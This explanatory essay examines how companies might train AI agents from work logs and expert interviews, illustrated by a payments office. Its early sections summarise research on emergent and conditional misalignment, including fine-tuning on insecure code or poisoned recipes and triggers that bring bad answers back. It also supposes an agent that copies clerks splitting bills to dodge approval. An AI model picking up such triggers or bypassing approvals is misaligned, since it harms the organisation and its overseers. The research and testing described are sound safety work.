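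If so, the apparent reason for an answer should matter as much as the answer. Betley and colleagues tested this by keeping the flawed code but changing the requests, so that users asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose such as a class. Models trained on this version showed no broad misbehavior. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) similarly reports that identical text affected the model differently depending on the intent behind it.

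For most company records, the bigger risk is that the agent will copy a workaround, such as splitting invoices, rather than start to misbehave more broadly. These experiments don't show that a few bad examples are enough to cause broad misbehavior, because a large share of their examples were bad, and most were synthetic. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad examples, mild misbehavior appeared with 25% bad examples for health advice and 75% for code. Training on ordinary text written by people caused broad misbehavior only when the model had become slightly incoherent or had problems to begin with.

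But a low overall share of bad examples may be less reassuring than it seems. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of them for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest harmless. The model gave no bad answers to the standard questions, but when the researchers changed "I feel bored on a road trip" to a fishing trip, 8.7% of the answers were bad.

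The same thing happened with code. After training on a mixture with 20% insecure code, GPT-4.1 gave bad answers to at most about 2% of ordinary questions, but to 31.2% when it had to put the answer in a coding template. In GPT-4o, further training on 10,000 good conversations nearly eliminated bad answers to ordinary questions, but a few remained with the template.

This matters for a company because its agent works in the setting its training data came from. A general safety test would use questions about gender roles or boredom, but the payments agent handles invoices. The office should test it on invoices, including some that resemble the bad examples.

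### Labeling the flaw

A developer who knows what is wrong with some examples can say so in the training data. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained a model on math answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, adding the instruction "You always speak in Spanish." When they removed the instruction after training, the model answered in English, often in capitals. Their explanation is that the instruction already accounts for the Spanish, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its general behavior.

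In the insecure code experiment, the researchers added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to every training example. This greatly reduced misbehavior in unrelated conversations, but the models still wrote insecure code. An office that only labeled its examples as the work of a bad clerk might get an agent that behaved well in other tasks but still split bills.

More specific labels can reduce the flaw itself. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, trained a model to rate restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. In the training data, every review that mentioned ambiance scored 3 or 4, and every other review scored lower. A model that learned this shortcut did badly on test reviews with the opposite pattern. When the researchers instructed the model during training to give higher scores to reviews that mentioned ambiance, it recovered most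 of the lost accuracy.

This is the most relevant experiment for company data, because the examples contained an accidental pattern and no obvious wrongdoing. It also shows that the developer has to know which feature to name, since instructions that named the wrong one, such as food or shoe size, worked much worse. To label the split purchases, someone in the payments office would have to find them and learn that the clerks were avoiding the approver. They could learn this from an interview, but might not from the log alone.

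The wording of an instruction also matters. In another of Wichers and colleagues' tests, the instruction was to behave as if the user's answer was right, and replacing "behave" with "respond" made the instruction much less effective. Instructions generally worked better if they could produce the unwanted behavior before training, but *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) found that the ones it tried often couldn't do so.

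A label that explains bad behavior in the training data can also trigger that behavior later. Dubiński and colleagues retested GPT-4.1 after training it on insecure code that users had requested for teaching. It behaved well on ordinary questions but gave bad answers 7.1% of the time when a question mentioned preparing materials for a class. GPT-4o showed almost no such effect. In other experiments, the bad behavior returned even when instructions meant the opposite of the training label. An office that labeled its bad training examples "split to avoid approval" should check what its agent does after reading "never split a bill to avoid approval."

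Labeling the flaw is still better than leaving it unexplained, since labels usually reduced the misbehavior overall. But if the office can identify the bad rows well enough to label them, it can often remove them instead. Labels make more sense when the rows also contain something worth learning, such as how to deal with a difficult supplier.

### Reasons made up afterwards

This argument assumes experts can supply reasons worth recording. Shoppers who chose among identical stockings gave sincere reasons that had little to do with their choice, and experts in interviews may do the same.

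A made-up reason does the most harm when the office wants to reproduce a skill. Suppose a clerk stops a fraudulent invoice because the logo looks slightly wrong, but later says the unusual amount was the reason. A program that checks amounts will miss the next forgery if its amount is ordinary. A model trained on scans of the invoices might catch it.

But an office often wants a reason to help it decide a new case, and a reason can do that even if it didn't cause the past behavior. The head of payments may have inherited the $5,000 limit from a predecessor who copied it from another company. As long as the head of payments agrees that nobody should be able to send out that much money alone, that is still a good reason to add up the two furniture bills. Similarly, a doctor may avoid tetracycline out of habit, but the risk of stained teeth still shows when to make an exception.

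The results from Kutasov and colleagues support this. Claude drafted the advice and then rewrote it to fit a document Anthropic had already written, so many of the explanations came after the answers they explained. The explanations still improved the model's behavior in situations the advice never mentioned. That makes sense if training depends on whether an explanation identifies the right action in new cases, not on where it came from.

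Some made-up reasons sound good but pick out the wrong cases, so an interviewer should test them. If the limit exists to stop one person from sending out large sums alone, it should also apply to a $6,000 refund, even if the manual mentions only purchases. If the head of payments says it shouldn't, either the reason is incomplete or the office has overlooked a risk. The interviewer could also ask again a few weeks later, with the questions in a different order, to see whether the answer is stable.

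The office can also check some reasons against its own records. If Clerk A says the bills had to be split because Manager B was away, an analyst can compare the dates of the split bills with Manager B's leave. If half of the bills are from weeks when Manager B was at work, the absence can't be the whole explanation.

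## Whose intentions the model follows

Once the office knows why Clerk A splits bills, somebody still has to decide whether the agent should do the same. Clerk A and the head of payments disagree about that. At least six people or groups could claim to be the agent's principal, and their intentions reach it in different ways.

| Possible principal | How elicitation brings in its intentions | How traces bring them in |
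|---|---|---|
| Owners, through their board | Written policies, and interviews if anyone asks for them | Only where staff follow the policies |
| Managers | Interviews, and a say in who else gets one | Approvals, corrections and the choice of records |
| Recorded workers | Interviews, if somebody invites them | Nearly every row |
| Customers (here, the departments that order goods) | Surveys and service agreements | Requests and complaints, but little from people who gave up |
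| Regulators | Laws and guidance, often through a compliance officer | Required steps and fields, and the findings of audits |
| The model's developer | A published description of how the model should behave | Training that took place before the company's data arrived |

Interviews give more weight to people with the standing to be asked, usually managers and recognized experts, while logged behavior gives more weight to whoever does the most recorded work. The organization's owners bear the loss if a fraudulent payment goes out, but almost none of their actions appear in the log.

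### Routines as truces

The log may not reflect even the clerks' intentions very well. The economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter argued in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982) that a routine is partly a truce between managers and staff, who want different things but on most days don't fight about it. Staff do the usual amount of work, managers give the usual praise and criticism, and neither side demands a big change in the terms. Nelson and Winter thought fear of upsetting the truce could stop an organization from making a change that looks obvious to an outsider.

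Suppose the head of payments wants a second approval for all of the 200 purchases between $5,000 and $10,000, and the clerks want none. Over the years they have settled on about 60. The clerks don't split bills from new suppliers, and Manager B doesn't add up bills from old ones. Nobody ever wanted 60 or wrote it down. A program inferring goals from these rows could easily infer a mild preference for second approvals, which nobody in the office has.

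The agent described earlier, which splits all 200 bills, gives the clerks more than the truce did. A more careful model could learn to treat new suppliers differently and reproduce the truce exactly. But the head of payments tolerated the splitting partly to keep the peace with the clerks, and an agent doesn't complain about waiting for Manager B. If the agent takes over the work, the head of payments may see no reason to keep allowing the splitting, though the departments waiting for their chairs might want it to continue.

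An analyst can't tell from a log which routines are compromises between groups and which are just good ways of doing a job. To find out, the analyst could ask the head of payments and the clerks separately what they would change. If they want to move the same practice in opposite directions, it is probably a compromise.

### Why instructions run out

Interviewing the head of payments avoids the compromise, but it doesn't produce a complete statement of what that person wants. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist, and Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, explain why in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018). They compare the instructions people give an AI system to contracts, which economists and lawyers have long known are incomplete. The parties can't foresee everything, writing down every contingency would cost too much, and some things that matter to them are too hard to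 measure or to prove in court.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a robot that earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room. When a vase is in its path, the robot knocks it over because the reward doesn't cover vases. A person hired to carry boxes would walk around the vase, although the employment contract doesn't cover vases either. The person knows that employers generally don't want their property broken and that breaking it has consequences. Customs, courts and other people's disapproval supply the terms that the contract leaves out. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that AI systems also need some way to learn and apply these outside norms.

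In 2018 this was a distant prospect, but current language models know a great deal about what employers want. The harder problem is that different outside norms can fill the same gap. If the manual doesn't cover an order that three departments share, the agent could use accounting textbooks, the clerks' habits or the purpose of the $5,000 limit. Accountants would probably add up the whole order, while the clerks would usually bill each department separately, so whoever chooses which of these the agent consults controls much of what it does.

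### The developer's specification

A language model already has some norms when a company buys it, because its developer has trained it to behave in certain ways. OpenAI publishes its intentions for its models in the Model Spec. The version it announced in October 2026, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, has five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness is the foundation, and it means that models should serve what people value and ordinarily treat instructions as the clearest signal of that. They do so within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets, and subject to human oversight.

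This limits what an agent should learn from a company's records. Suppose the office's clerks often emailed suppliers that a late payment "went out yesterday" when it hadn't. If the agent looks up those emails as examples of how to answer a supplier, the value of honesty should stop it from copying the lie. The clerks may have lied because a manager wanted them to, but the agent should still follow the developer's intention.

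Elicited rules also have an advantage in how the model treats instructions. If the office's instructions require the agent to add up split bills, and the past cases it looks up all show split bills going through, the agent should follow the instructions. Earlier versions of the Model Spec, from 2025, ranked OpenAI's instructions first, then those of the business that builds a product on the model, then those of the person using it. By default, a document that the model looked up had no authority of its own. Under that ranking, the office could overrule Clerk A if Clerk A asked the agent to split a bill. The people in the old records had no rank, but their habits could still influence the agent where the instructions left a gap.

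Further training makes it less certain that a model will follow its developer's intentions. A specification describes what the developer wants, but training only makes the model likely to comply. In the experiments with insecure code, training on 6,000 examples undid some of the developer's work. A company that trains a model on its own logs may therefore accidentally weaken the limits the developer set, and should test for that afterwards.

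### Two teams and a board

Even when all the records are honest, their number determines whose habits the model learns. Suppose the office has two teams that handle similar invoices. One supplies 8,000 cases and approves 90% of them without checking the supplier's details. The other supplies 2,000 cases and approves 20% without checks. If the model can't see which team handled an invoice, it learns the overall share:

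> (8,000 × 0.9 + 2,000 × 0.2) / 10,000 = 7,600 / 10,000 = 76%

Neither team works this way. The first team has four times as much influence as the second because it has four times as many rows, and it may have more rows because it skips the checks. An analyst can change the balance by weighting some rows more heavily in training.

| How the rows count | Share approved without checks if the model samples | What the model does if it takes the most common action |
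|---|---|---|
| Every invoice counts once | 76% | Never checks |
| Each team counts equally | 55% | Never checks |
| The second team's invoices count six times | 48% | Always checks |

The seemingly technical choice between the weightings in the last two rows of the table determines whether the agent checks every invoice or none, and nothing in the data can show which weighting is right. The switch happens when each of the second team's invoices is counted about 5.3 times.

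Giving the model the team's name would keep the two habits separate. It would learn 90% for one team and 20% for the other, and somebody would have to choose which team it should imitate for each new invoice.

The board wrote the policy on checks, but none of the logged decisions are its own. Suppose its policy would let only 5% of these invoices through unchecked, for example small bills from suppliers the office has paid for years. No weighting of the two teams' decisions can produce 5%, because a weighted average of 20% and 90% can't be below 20%. The model might pick out the right invoices if the second team's few unchecked approvals were mostly of this kind, but it would still approve too many without checks. To get what the board wants, the office has to put the policy into the system directly or label cases according to it.

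### Who counts as a top performer

A common solution is to train the model mainly on the best people's work, as the software firm did when it gave extra weight to top performers' chats for its support assistant. But who counts as best depends on the measure. If the office ranks its teams by invoices per hour, the first team comes out ahead, and a model trained only on that team skips 90% of the checks. If it ranks them by how little money they lose to fraud, the second team probably comes out ahead, and the model skips 20%. Ranking by fewest supplier complaints would put the first team ahead again, since it pays sooner.

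The person who picks the measure therefore has more influence over the model than any clerk. That person may be an analyst who chose invoices per hour because the log already included it, and the board may never learn that anyone made a choice.

Elicitation has the same problem, because somebody chooses whom to interview. An engineer who asks the head of payments for "your best clerk" gets the head's idea of a good clerk. Similarly, Clancey remarked that MYCIN's rules represented what three particular doctors knew. But a disagreement between two interviews is easy to notice. If one clerk says to call every new supplier and another says not to bother, the engineer has two conflicting rules and can take them to the board. The training program reduces the same disagreement to a single figure, 76%, without alerting anybody.

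### Meta's recording program

In 2026, people started to object to the planned use of their behavior as training data. The best-documented case is Meta's program, the Model Capability Initiative. In April, Reuters reporters Paul and Horwitz saw internal memos announcing software that would capture mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes on US employees' computers. It would run on a list of work-related apps and websites and take occasional screenshots. Meta wanted the data because its models still struggled with tasks such as using dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts. A spokesman said the company would use the data only to train models, not to assess performance.

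When Meta employees asked whether they could opt out of the program, chief technology officer Andrew Bosworth replied that they couldn't on a work laptop, according to Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data*. Bosworth had also described a future in which AI agents "primarily do the work" while employees direct and review them. The same week, Meta confirmed that it would lay off about 8,000 people, a tenth of its workforce. Privacy law and worker protections kept the program out of Europe.

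Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, defended the program at a staff meeting on April 30. In leaked audio, he said AI models learn from "watching really smart people do things" and that Meta's employees were on average significantly more intelligent than the contractors it could hire to produce such data. Common Dreams quotes an assurance from the meeting that no human was watching what people did on their computers.

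More than 1,600 employees had signed a petition against the program by the end of May, according to WIRED's *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program*. They warned that collecting the data risked leaks. In early June, Meta let employees pause the recording for 30 minutes at a time and allowed those who handled sensitive content or had a poor connection at home to apply for an exemption. It also promised to summarize what people typed instead of recording their exact words, as heise online's *After protests* reports.

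The petitioners were soon proved right about leaks. On June 22, a security notice revealed that anyone inside Meta could access program data in 45,000 database tables. According to WIRED, the tables included private conversations and performance information. Bosworth admitted that the program had not met the standards in its own privacy review. The company said it had no sign that any employee had accessed the data improperly, but it paused the program the same day. One employee, quoted by Paul and Singh, pointed out that thousands of staff had looked at their own tax and medical records on their work computers.

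A Meta vice president, Stephane Kasriel, told staff that the program would restart only when the company was confident in its protections. Kasriel added that Meta already had enough data to judge whether the program was worth continuing, according to *Meta Stops Employee Tracking Program Over Security Concerns* (Ramirez, 2026). Business Standard reported that the program was still suspended in mid-September. Meta had not canceled it but indicated that participation would be optional if it resumed. By then the petition had more than 1,800 signatures, and Meta had not said whether it had trained any models on the data.

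Records of employees' keystrokes and screens show which messages people answer first and which warnings they dismiss, as well as how they use a dropdown menu. A model trained on enough of these records would probably learn some of those habits along with the skills. Knowing how to use a menu doesn't favor one principal over another, and if Meta's model had learned only skills like that, the dispute would have been mostly about privacy and jobs. But Meta is both the employer and the model's developer, and it wanted to build agents for everyday computer tasks in general, so its employees' habits could have ended up in agents working for people who knew nothing about them.

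### colleague.skill and the response to it

In China, the argument was about copying particular people. An open-source project called colleague.skill turned a coworker's files and chats into instructions that an AI agent could use to imitate how that person worked. Caixin Global describes it as part of a wider trend of companies trying to keep employees' judgment after they leave. Li Yao, a former video editor, found that her old employer was using an AI clone of her voice in ads without her consent. She spent her evenings looking for the ads and reporting them, but new ones kept appearing.

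Within a week of colleague.skill going viral, somebody released a counter-tool called anti-distillation.skill, where "distillation" means turning a person's expertise into a model. Workers whose employers ask them to document their jobs can run the document through the tool, which replaces the important insights with what Caixin Global calls "correct but useless nonsense", and keep the original for themselves. The tool attracted over 4 million views, which measure interest rather than how many workers handed in an altered document. Another tool, keep-a-hand.skill, helps workers decide what to hold back by separating standard procedures, which they can give up, from skills that would be hard to replace, like critical judgment.

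A clerk in the payments office might have written, "If the bank account has changed, call the old number, even for $50." Reworded so that no manager would object, the rule could become "Verify supplier details carefully in line with company policy," which doesn't tell an agent when to call or which number to use.

An agent made with colleague.skill copies one person's methods, but somebody else decides what to use them for. It might write to suppliers in Clerk A's style and refuse payments that Clerk A would have approved. Qian and Yu (2026) point out in *When workers become ‘skills’* that people may assume such output reflects the views of the person copied, who can usually do little to correct it. They also ask who owns knowledge that came partly from the company's training and partly from a worker's own experience, and who should benefit each time an agent uses it.

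Correction at least should be fairly easy in this case, since the company could show the written skill to the worker.

### How being recorded changes the record

Both cases show that people respond to being recorded, so a company can't assume its records will keep showing how people work. At Meta, some employees repeatedly ignored the request for consent and others found a way to disable the software, according to heise online. The Free Press Journal reports that some refused to install it.

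Gaps like these matter most when the missing people work differently from the rest. Suppose the payments office lets its staff pause the recording for sensitive tasks. The careful team pauses more often because it spends more time looking at suppliers' bank details, so half of its 2,000 cases are missing from the log. The log now holds 7,400 unchecked approvals out of 9,000 cases, and the model learns to approve without checking 82% of the time instead of 76%. This privacy measure therefore makes the agent less careful with suppliers' money. The office could correct for this by counting that team's remaining cases twice, but only if it knows how many are missing and has no reason to think they were unusual.

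People who know that a model will learn from the log may also keep recording but change what they do. A clerk might stop splitting bills, at least for a while, which could be an improvement because the model would learn something closer to the written rule. But the engineers who entered false temperatures to get correct answers from faulty software might also go back to the official method, and the model would then learn to produce wrong answers.

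The work may also move to where nobody records it. If clerks start settling awkward payments by phone, the log will look cleaner even though the office still works the same way.

Experts who fear being replaced can also leave things out of interviews on purpose, but an interviewer has a better chance of noticing. If an expert claims to "verify details carefully," the interviewer can ask what they would do about a particular $4,900 invoice, and a vague answer will be obvious. A developer who receives 10,000 washed documents may not discover the omissions until the agent fails.

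### The employers' case and the workers' case

Employers have good reasons to want this data. They pay for the work and are responsible for its results, and much of what an employee knows came from colleagues and company training. When an experienced person leaves, those who stay have to relearn what that person knew. Recordings of real work also show things no one thinks to mention in an interview. New employees can benefit too, as the less experienced support agents did from an assistant trained on their colleagues' chats.

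Workers can reply that they agreed to do a job, and that most of their contracts didn't mention training a replacement. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe this kind of gap, and employers have been filling it in their own favor. Qian and Yu argue that exchanging labor for pay doesn't transfer the judgment a person has built up over years. Workers also have less power to refuse than a data supplier would. Meta's employees learned in one week that the company would record them, that they couldn't opt out, and that one in ten of them would lose their jobs.

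Chinese law gives workers some protection. According to Caixin Global, Chinese courts have begun to rule that an upgrade to AI doesn't automatically justify changing someone's employment terms. The law also protects a recognizable voice or style, and lets employers process personal information only when it is necessary for managing staff. But a worker who sues has to show that the company trained a model on their data, which is extremely difficult. Some experts want "data dividends", which would give workers a share of the value their skills produce.

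The employer has a strong case for deciding what the agent should do. The head of payments is responsible for the money and should decide how the agent handles a $9,400 order, within the law and the board's policy, even if every clerk would split the bill. But that authority doesn't entitle the company to teach the agent from everything a clerk has typed. I find the workers' case stronger on this point, particularly when the recording is compulsory and the company plans to cut jobs.

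Consent would also help the employer. Clerks who agree to take part and expect to benefit have less reason to pause the recorder or hand in useless documents. They may also explain why they split the bills. The office would probably get fewer records, and the clerks who agreed might differ from those who refused, so it would still have to check whose work was missing.

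## Using logs and expert interviews together

Clerks who agree to explain their work can tell an interviewer things that aren't in the log, and reading the log can remind them of things they would never have thought to mention. An office can use both by starting with the log, asking the clerks who did the work about what it finds, and giving the model their answers along with the records.

### From a pattern to an instruction

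An analyst first looks for recurring patterns in the log, especially ones that depart from the prescribed process. Process-mining software can do much of this once someone has linked the invoices that belong to the same purchase. The patterns show what the clerks ordinarily do and how often they do it.

The interviewer then shows experts a few real cases of each pattern and asks questions such as "Why did Northside bill these chairs in two parts?" The experts give reasons, and sometimes facts the log doesn't record, such as which invoices made up one order.

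Next, someone with decision-making authority marks each pattern as a rule, a permitted exception, a workaround or an error. In the payments office, this would be the head of payments.

| Pattern in the log | What the office learns by asking | Mark | What the agent gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks wait a day before paying some regular suppliers | The supplier's bank account had changed, and the clerk was calling the old number | Rule, though nobody had written it down | The rule, its reason and these cases as examples |
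| Delta Printing gets its money before it delivers | The head of payments agreed to this because Delta prints to order | Permitted exception | The exception and its reason, for Delta only |
| Northside bills large orders in two parts | Clerks didn't want to wait for Manager B | Workaround | The same cases, with a second approval added |
| Cleaning bills have tax code A | Clerks misread the tax rule | Error | The same cases, with code B |

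Finally, the developers put the marks and reasons into the agent's instructions, or train the model on the corrected cases with the reasons attached. The office may also have to fix the problem that led staff to use a workaround. If approvals take a week whenever Manager B is away, an agent that follows the rule will leave departments waiting for their chairs, so the office needs a deputy approver.

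### Sixteen hours instead of 150

Suppose 3,000 of the office's 10,000 invoices in a year depart from the prescribed process. Of these, 2,800 fall into 12 recurring patterns, and the other 200 are single cases. An expert needs three minutes to review one invoice and half an hour to discuss a pattern.

| How the expert reviews them | Calculation | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Every invoice separately | 3,000 × 3 minutes | 150 hours |
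| Patterns together, single cases separately | 12 × 30 minutes + 200 × 3 minutes | 16 hours |

The single cases take up 10 of the 16 hours of experts' time. The office could also ask a second expert every question, which would bring the total to only 32 hours. Neither total includes the analyst's time.

Grouping saves time because one answer covers hundreds of invoices, but that answer may be wrong for some of them. Suppose the clerks split 140 purchases, 133 to save time and 7 to hide things the head of payments would have refused. At three minutes each, half an hour is enough to look at ten purchases. If the analyst picks the ten at random, there is a 59% chance that they include none of the seven, and the office will conclude that the clerks split all 140 to save time.

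Choosing the cases deliberately makes this more likely to work. The analyst could take the largest purchases, a few from each clerk, and some from weeks when approvals were quick, since impatience doesn't explain those well.

The 16 hours also don't cover the 7,000 invoices that seem to follow the process. Some of these may deviate from it in ways the log doesn't show, just as a nurse's scan of a barcode on a doorjamb looks like a correct scan. Reviewing a random 100 of the 7,000 would add five hours.

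### Michie's refinement cycle

Experts and computers were already taking turns like this in the 1980s. Michie had noticed that experts train apprentices mostly by setting a carefully ordered series of examples rather than by reciting rules. In Michie's cycle, the expert supplies examples with the right decision for each, and a program derives rules that fit the examples and shows them to the expert. The expert then considers whether the rules make sense and can be checked mentally. An expert who dislikes a rule can edit it directly, but more often adds examples that correct it, and the program derives the rules again.

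Once the system is in use, customer complaints start a second cycle, in which an engineer and an expert work together to find the mistake.

Michie describes two systems built this way. WILLARD forecast severe thunderstorms in the central United States. Its builders used about 140 examples, out of some nine million possible situations, and its forecasts compared favorably with those of the national forecasting center on a number of test cases. EARL diagnosed faults in large electrical transformers and agreed with the expert it was based on in all 30 test cases. Michie gives few details of either test, and EARL's result shows only that it reproduced the expert's diagnoses in those cases.

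A few examples could be enough partly because an expert who is teaching picks informative ones. An office that takes its first examples from a log instead would have to ask the clerks which cases are missing.

The cycle works only if the expert can read the rules. The chess master who looked at Quinlan's learned program couldn't understand it, and Michie's colleagues responded by dividing large problems into small ones. WILLARD, for example, had 30 modules with one decision rule each. With a neural network, an expert would have to review its answers to particular cases instead.

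### Correcting one case at a time

With ripple-down rules, an expert adds a rule when the system gives a wrong answer. Paul Compton and colleagues in Sydney developed the method in the late 1980s because they were having trouble maintaining Garvan ES-1, an expert system that interpreted thyroid tests. It had about 650 rules, and a small change to one could affect the results of others. Gaines and Compton report in *Induction of Ripple-Down Rules Applied to Modeling Large Databases* that rebuilding the system with the new method raised the rate at which experts could add rules from about two a day to ten an hour.

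The method is based on the idea that experts justify their conclusions rather than explain how they reached them, and that the justification depends on the context (Richards, 2009, *Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research*). So the system shows a pathologist two patients, and the pathologist says what makes them different instead of giving a general rule.

Gaines and Compton give an example from the thyroid system, using numbers in place of the names of diagnoses. One rule gave diagnosis 32 when two measures of thyroid hormone were low. An exception to that rule gave diagnosis 11 if TSH, the hormone that stimulates the thyroid, was high. A patient had low levels on both measures and high TSH, so the system chose 11, but the correct diagnosis was 15.

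The system then brought up the only earlier patient to whom it had applied that exception, and listed how the two differed. One difference was that the new patient's record had a "sick" mark and the earlier patient's didn't. The expert chose that difference, and the system added it as a further exception:

- If both thyroid measures are low, the diagnosis is 32.
  - But if TSH is high, it is 11.
    - But if the patient is also sick, it is 15.

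The earlier patient keeps diagnosis 11, because that patient wasn't sick. The new exception can affect only patients the system would otherwise have given an 11 by the same route, so the expert didn't need to know the other rules.

In the payments office, an agent might approve a $4,600 invoice from Northside that the head of payments would have held. The system would then display a similar invoice the agent had rightly approved, perhaps one for $4,700 from Delta Printing, and prompt the head of payments to explain how the two differ. The head of payments would answer that Northside had sent a second bill for the same order.

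The log has no column for orders, but the head of payments can add one. Gaines and Compton consider this an important advantage of involving a person. When two cases with identical records need different answers, an expert may know what else to record in future, while a program can use only the columns it was given.

The corrected rule uses "sick" to determine when the diagnosis changes, but it still doesn't include the reason sickness matters, so it has the same weakness as MYCIN's tetracycline rule. An office that uses this method should ask for a sentence of explanation with each correction.

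### How ripple-down rules fared in use

The first system that experts built this way, PEIRS, added comments to laboratory reports at St Vincent's Hospital in Sydney from 1991 to 1995. According to *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules*, a junior pathologist wrote about 2,000 rules for it. It commented on about 100 of the laboratory's 500 reports a day, and a pathologist checked the comments. The hospital stopped using PEIRS when it brought in a new information system that couldn't exchange data with PEIRS.

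Some of its developers then founded a company, Pacific Knowledge Systems, whose customers have built more than 800 sets of rules, the largest containing about 16,000 rules. Adding a rule typically takes a pathologist a minute or two. For one set of 3,000 rules, experts spent about 28 hours in the first year and 10 hours or less in later years. Many of these figures come from the company, in which Compton owns a small share. Still, pathologists have kept adding rules for years, whereas most of the students who tried to write down how they graded lecturers gave up.

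Rules built by hand were also about as accurate as rules learned from the records. On 1,514 thyroid cases, hand-built ripple-down rules got 2.8% wrong. Gaines and Compton's program, which derived its rules from 8,000 earlier cases, got 2.3% wrong and needed 195 rules instead of 550. The program could use statistics on all the cases, while an expert reacted to one mistake at a time. Gaines and Compton suggest starting by hand, when there is little data and nobody is sure what to record, and letting a program take over more of the work later.

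Researchers at IBM found a clearer advantage for rules written by people when they compared ripple-down rules with two learning methods for cleaning up Indian street addresses. All three did about equally well on addresses from the area that supplied the training data. On addresses from all over India, the ripple-down rules did much better, presumably because the people who wrote the rules understood what an address should contain.

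The method can also preserve old mistakes. A company called Erudine used it to replace outdated software. Analysts looked at the old program's result for each case and wrote rules to reproduce it. If the old program had charged the wrong tax, an analyst following this procedure would have written a rule that made the same error.

### Testing written instructions

Much of what the experts contribute will end up in an agent's written instructions or skills. Tests from 2026 suggest that these can help a lot when people who know the job write them.

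*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested written skills on 87 automatically checked tasks, such as analyzing financial filings. Across 18 combinations of model and agent program, skills written by people raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. For three of the combinations, the model also wrote its own skills before a fresh copy attempted the task.

| Model | No skills | Skills the model wrote | Skills people wrote |
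|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

The models did worse with skills they had written themselves than with no skills. In a small sample of runs, Li and colleagues found that agents often never opened the skill files, and that some of those that did followed confidently worded mistakes in them.

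The models had only the task and its files to work from, with no records of anyone doing the job, so this isn't a test of skills derived from logs. The benefit of people's skills is also probably larger here than in an ordinary office, because Li and colleagues chose high-quality skills and rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) reports that performance dropped substantially when agents had to pick the right skills from among others.

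The most useful skills supplied specific facts. On a task about flood risk, a skill that named the statistical method the US Geological Survey uses raised the pass rate from 1.9% to 68.5%. Short and medium-length skills raised pass rates by about 20 percentage points. The longest ones made almost no difference, but only five tasks had skills that long.

On 13 tasks, people's skills made the results worse, often because the skill prescribed one correct method without explaining when it didn't apply. This is a good argument for recording each rule's limits and the reason for the rule.

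Results for software projects are less encouraging. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) studied the files that tell coding agents about a project. On 138 tasks from 12 projects, files written by the developers raised the success rate by an average of 2.4 percentage points, and files written by models lowered it by 2. Neither change was statistically significant, but the developers' files did significantly better than the models'. Both kinds raised costs by roughly a fifth.

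The agents did respond to the files. They used a tool called uv 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend including only instructions that an agent needs and can't already find in the project's documentation. For a payments agent, that would mean including the reason for the $5,000 limit and the norm about relatives, but not a description of the log's columns. People writing these files may be most likely to forget prohibitions. Bakal cites a study of 2,303 files for coding agents in which only 14.5% specified any security or governance constraints.

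Models can improve their own instructions if they get feedback when they fail. In *Evolve Where It Matters* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.5 solved 35 of the 87 SkillsBench tasks with skills it had written in advance, and 59 after up to five rounds of revision. After each failure, a model labeled every instruction as followed, not followed or not relevant to that run. The labels help distinguish wrong instructions, which need correcting, from ones the agent skipped, which may only need clearer wording. In one illustration, an agent ignores "Settle the total in USD" because every order is in euros, and the revised instruction makes clear that it must convert the total even then.

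Tan and colleagues revised the skills using the same tasks they scored them on, so the score of 59 doesn't show how well the skills would work on new tasks. The tasks also came with automatic checks, but there is no such check for whether a split bill is acceptable until the head of payments has decided.

### Tests that separate rule from habit

An agent that has learned the office's rules and one that has learned the clerks' habits will make the same decision on most invoices. To tell them apart, the office needs test cases on which they would decide differently. It should pair each forbidden payment with a permitted one, because an agent that refused every payment would do very well on a test containing only forbidden payments.

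| What the test checks | The agent should hold | The agent should pay |
|---|---|---|
| Rule or habit | Two $4,700 bills for one order of desks | Two $4,700 bills for separate orders from two departments |
| A policy that changed overnight | A $6,000 purchase the day before the limit rises to $7,500 | The same purchase a day later |
| A prohibited request that isn't in the log | A cleaning bill from a firm whose owner is the clerk's brother-in-law | The same bill from an unrelated firm, at 3 a.m. |

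In the desk example, an agent that copies the clerks will pay all four bills, and an agent with a crude rule about invoices on the same day will hold all four. To handle both pairs correctly, an agent has to find out which bills belong to the same order.

The policy test matters because records can quickly become misleading. Gaines and Compton divided 43,472 thyroid cases from about ten years into eight equal periods. Rules that their program derived from the first period were wrong for 4.3% of cases in the second period and 14.1% in the fifth. In a separate analysis, the largest disruption came in 1984, when the hospital changed its procedures. The payments office should also test a purchase ordered before the new limit takes effect and billed afterwards. If nobody knows the right answer, the head of payments has to choose one.

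For requests that aren't in the log, a general warning about unfamiliar cases would help a little. *Knowledge based systems that have some idea of their limits* describes the aim of a system that detects when a case is beyond its competence and requests help. According to Richards, one version kept a list of the values that had occurred with each conclusion and warned the pathologist about any others. The first payment at 3 a.m. would trigger such a warning, even though it's allowed. An ordinary $300 bill from the brother-in-law's firm might not, so the office has to test that prohibition directly.

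Passing one test of each kind is weak evidence that the agent is reliable. The office would need about 300 varied attempts at a forbidden payment, all unsuccessful, to be reasonably confident that the agent fails less than 1% of the time, by the same calculation as for clean records. Even then, the failure rate could be higher in use if real attempts differ from the tests.

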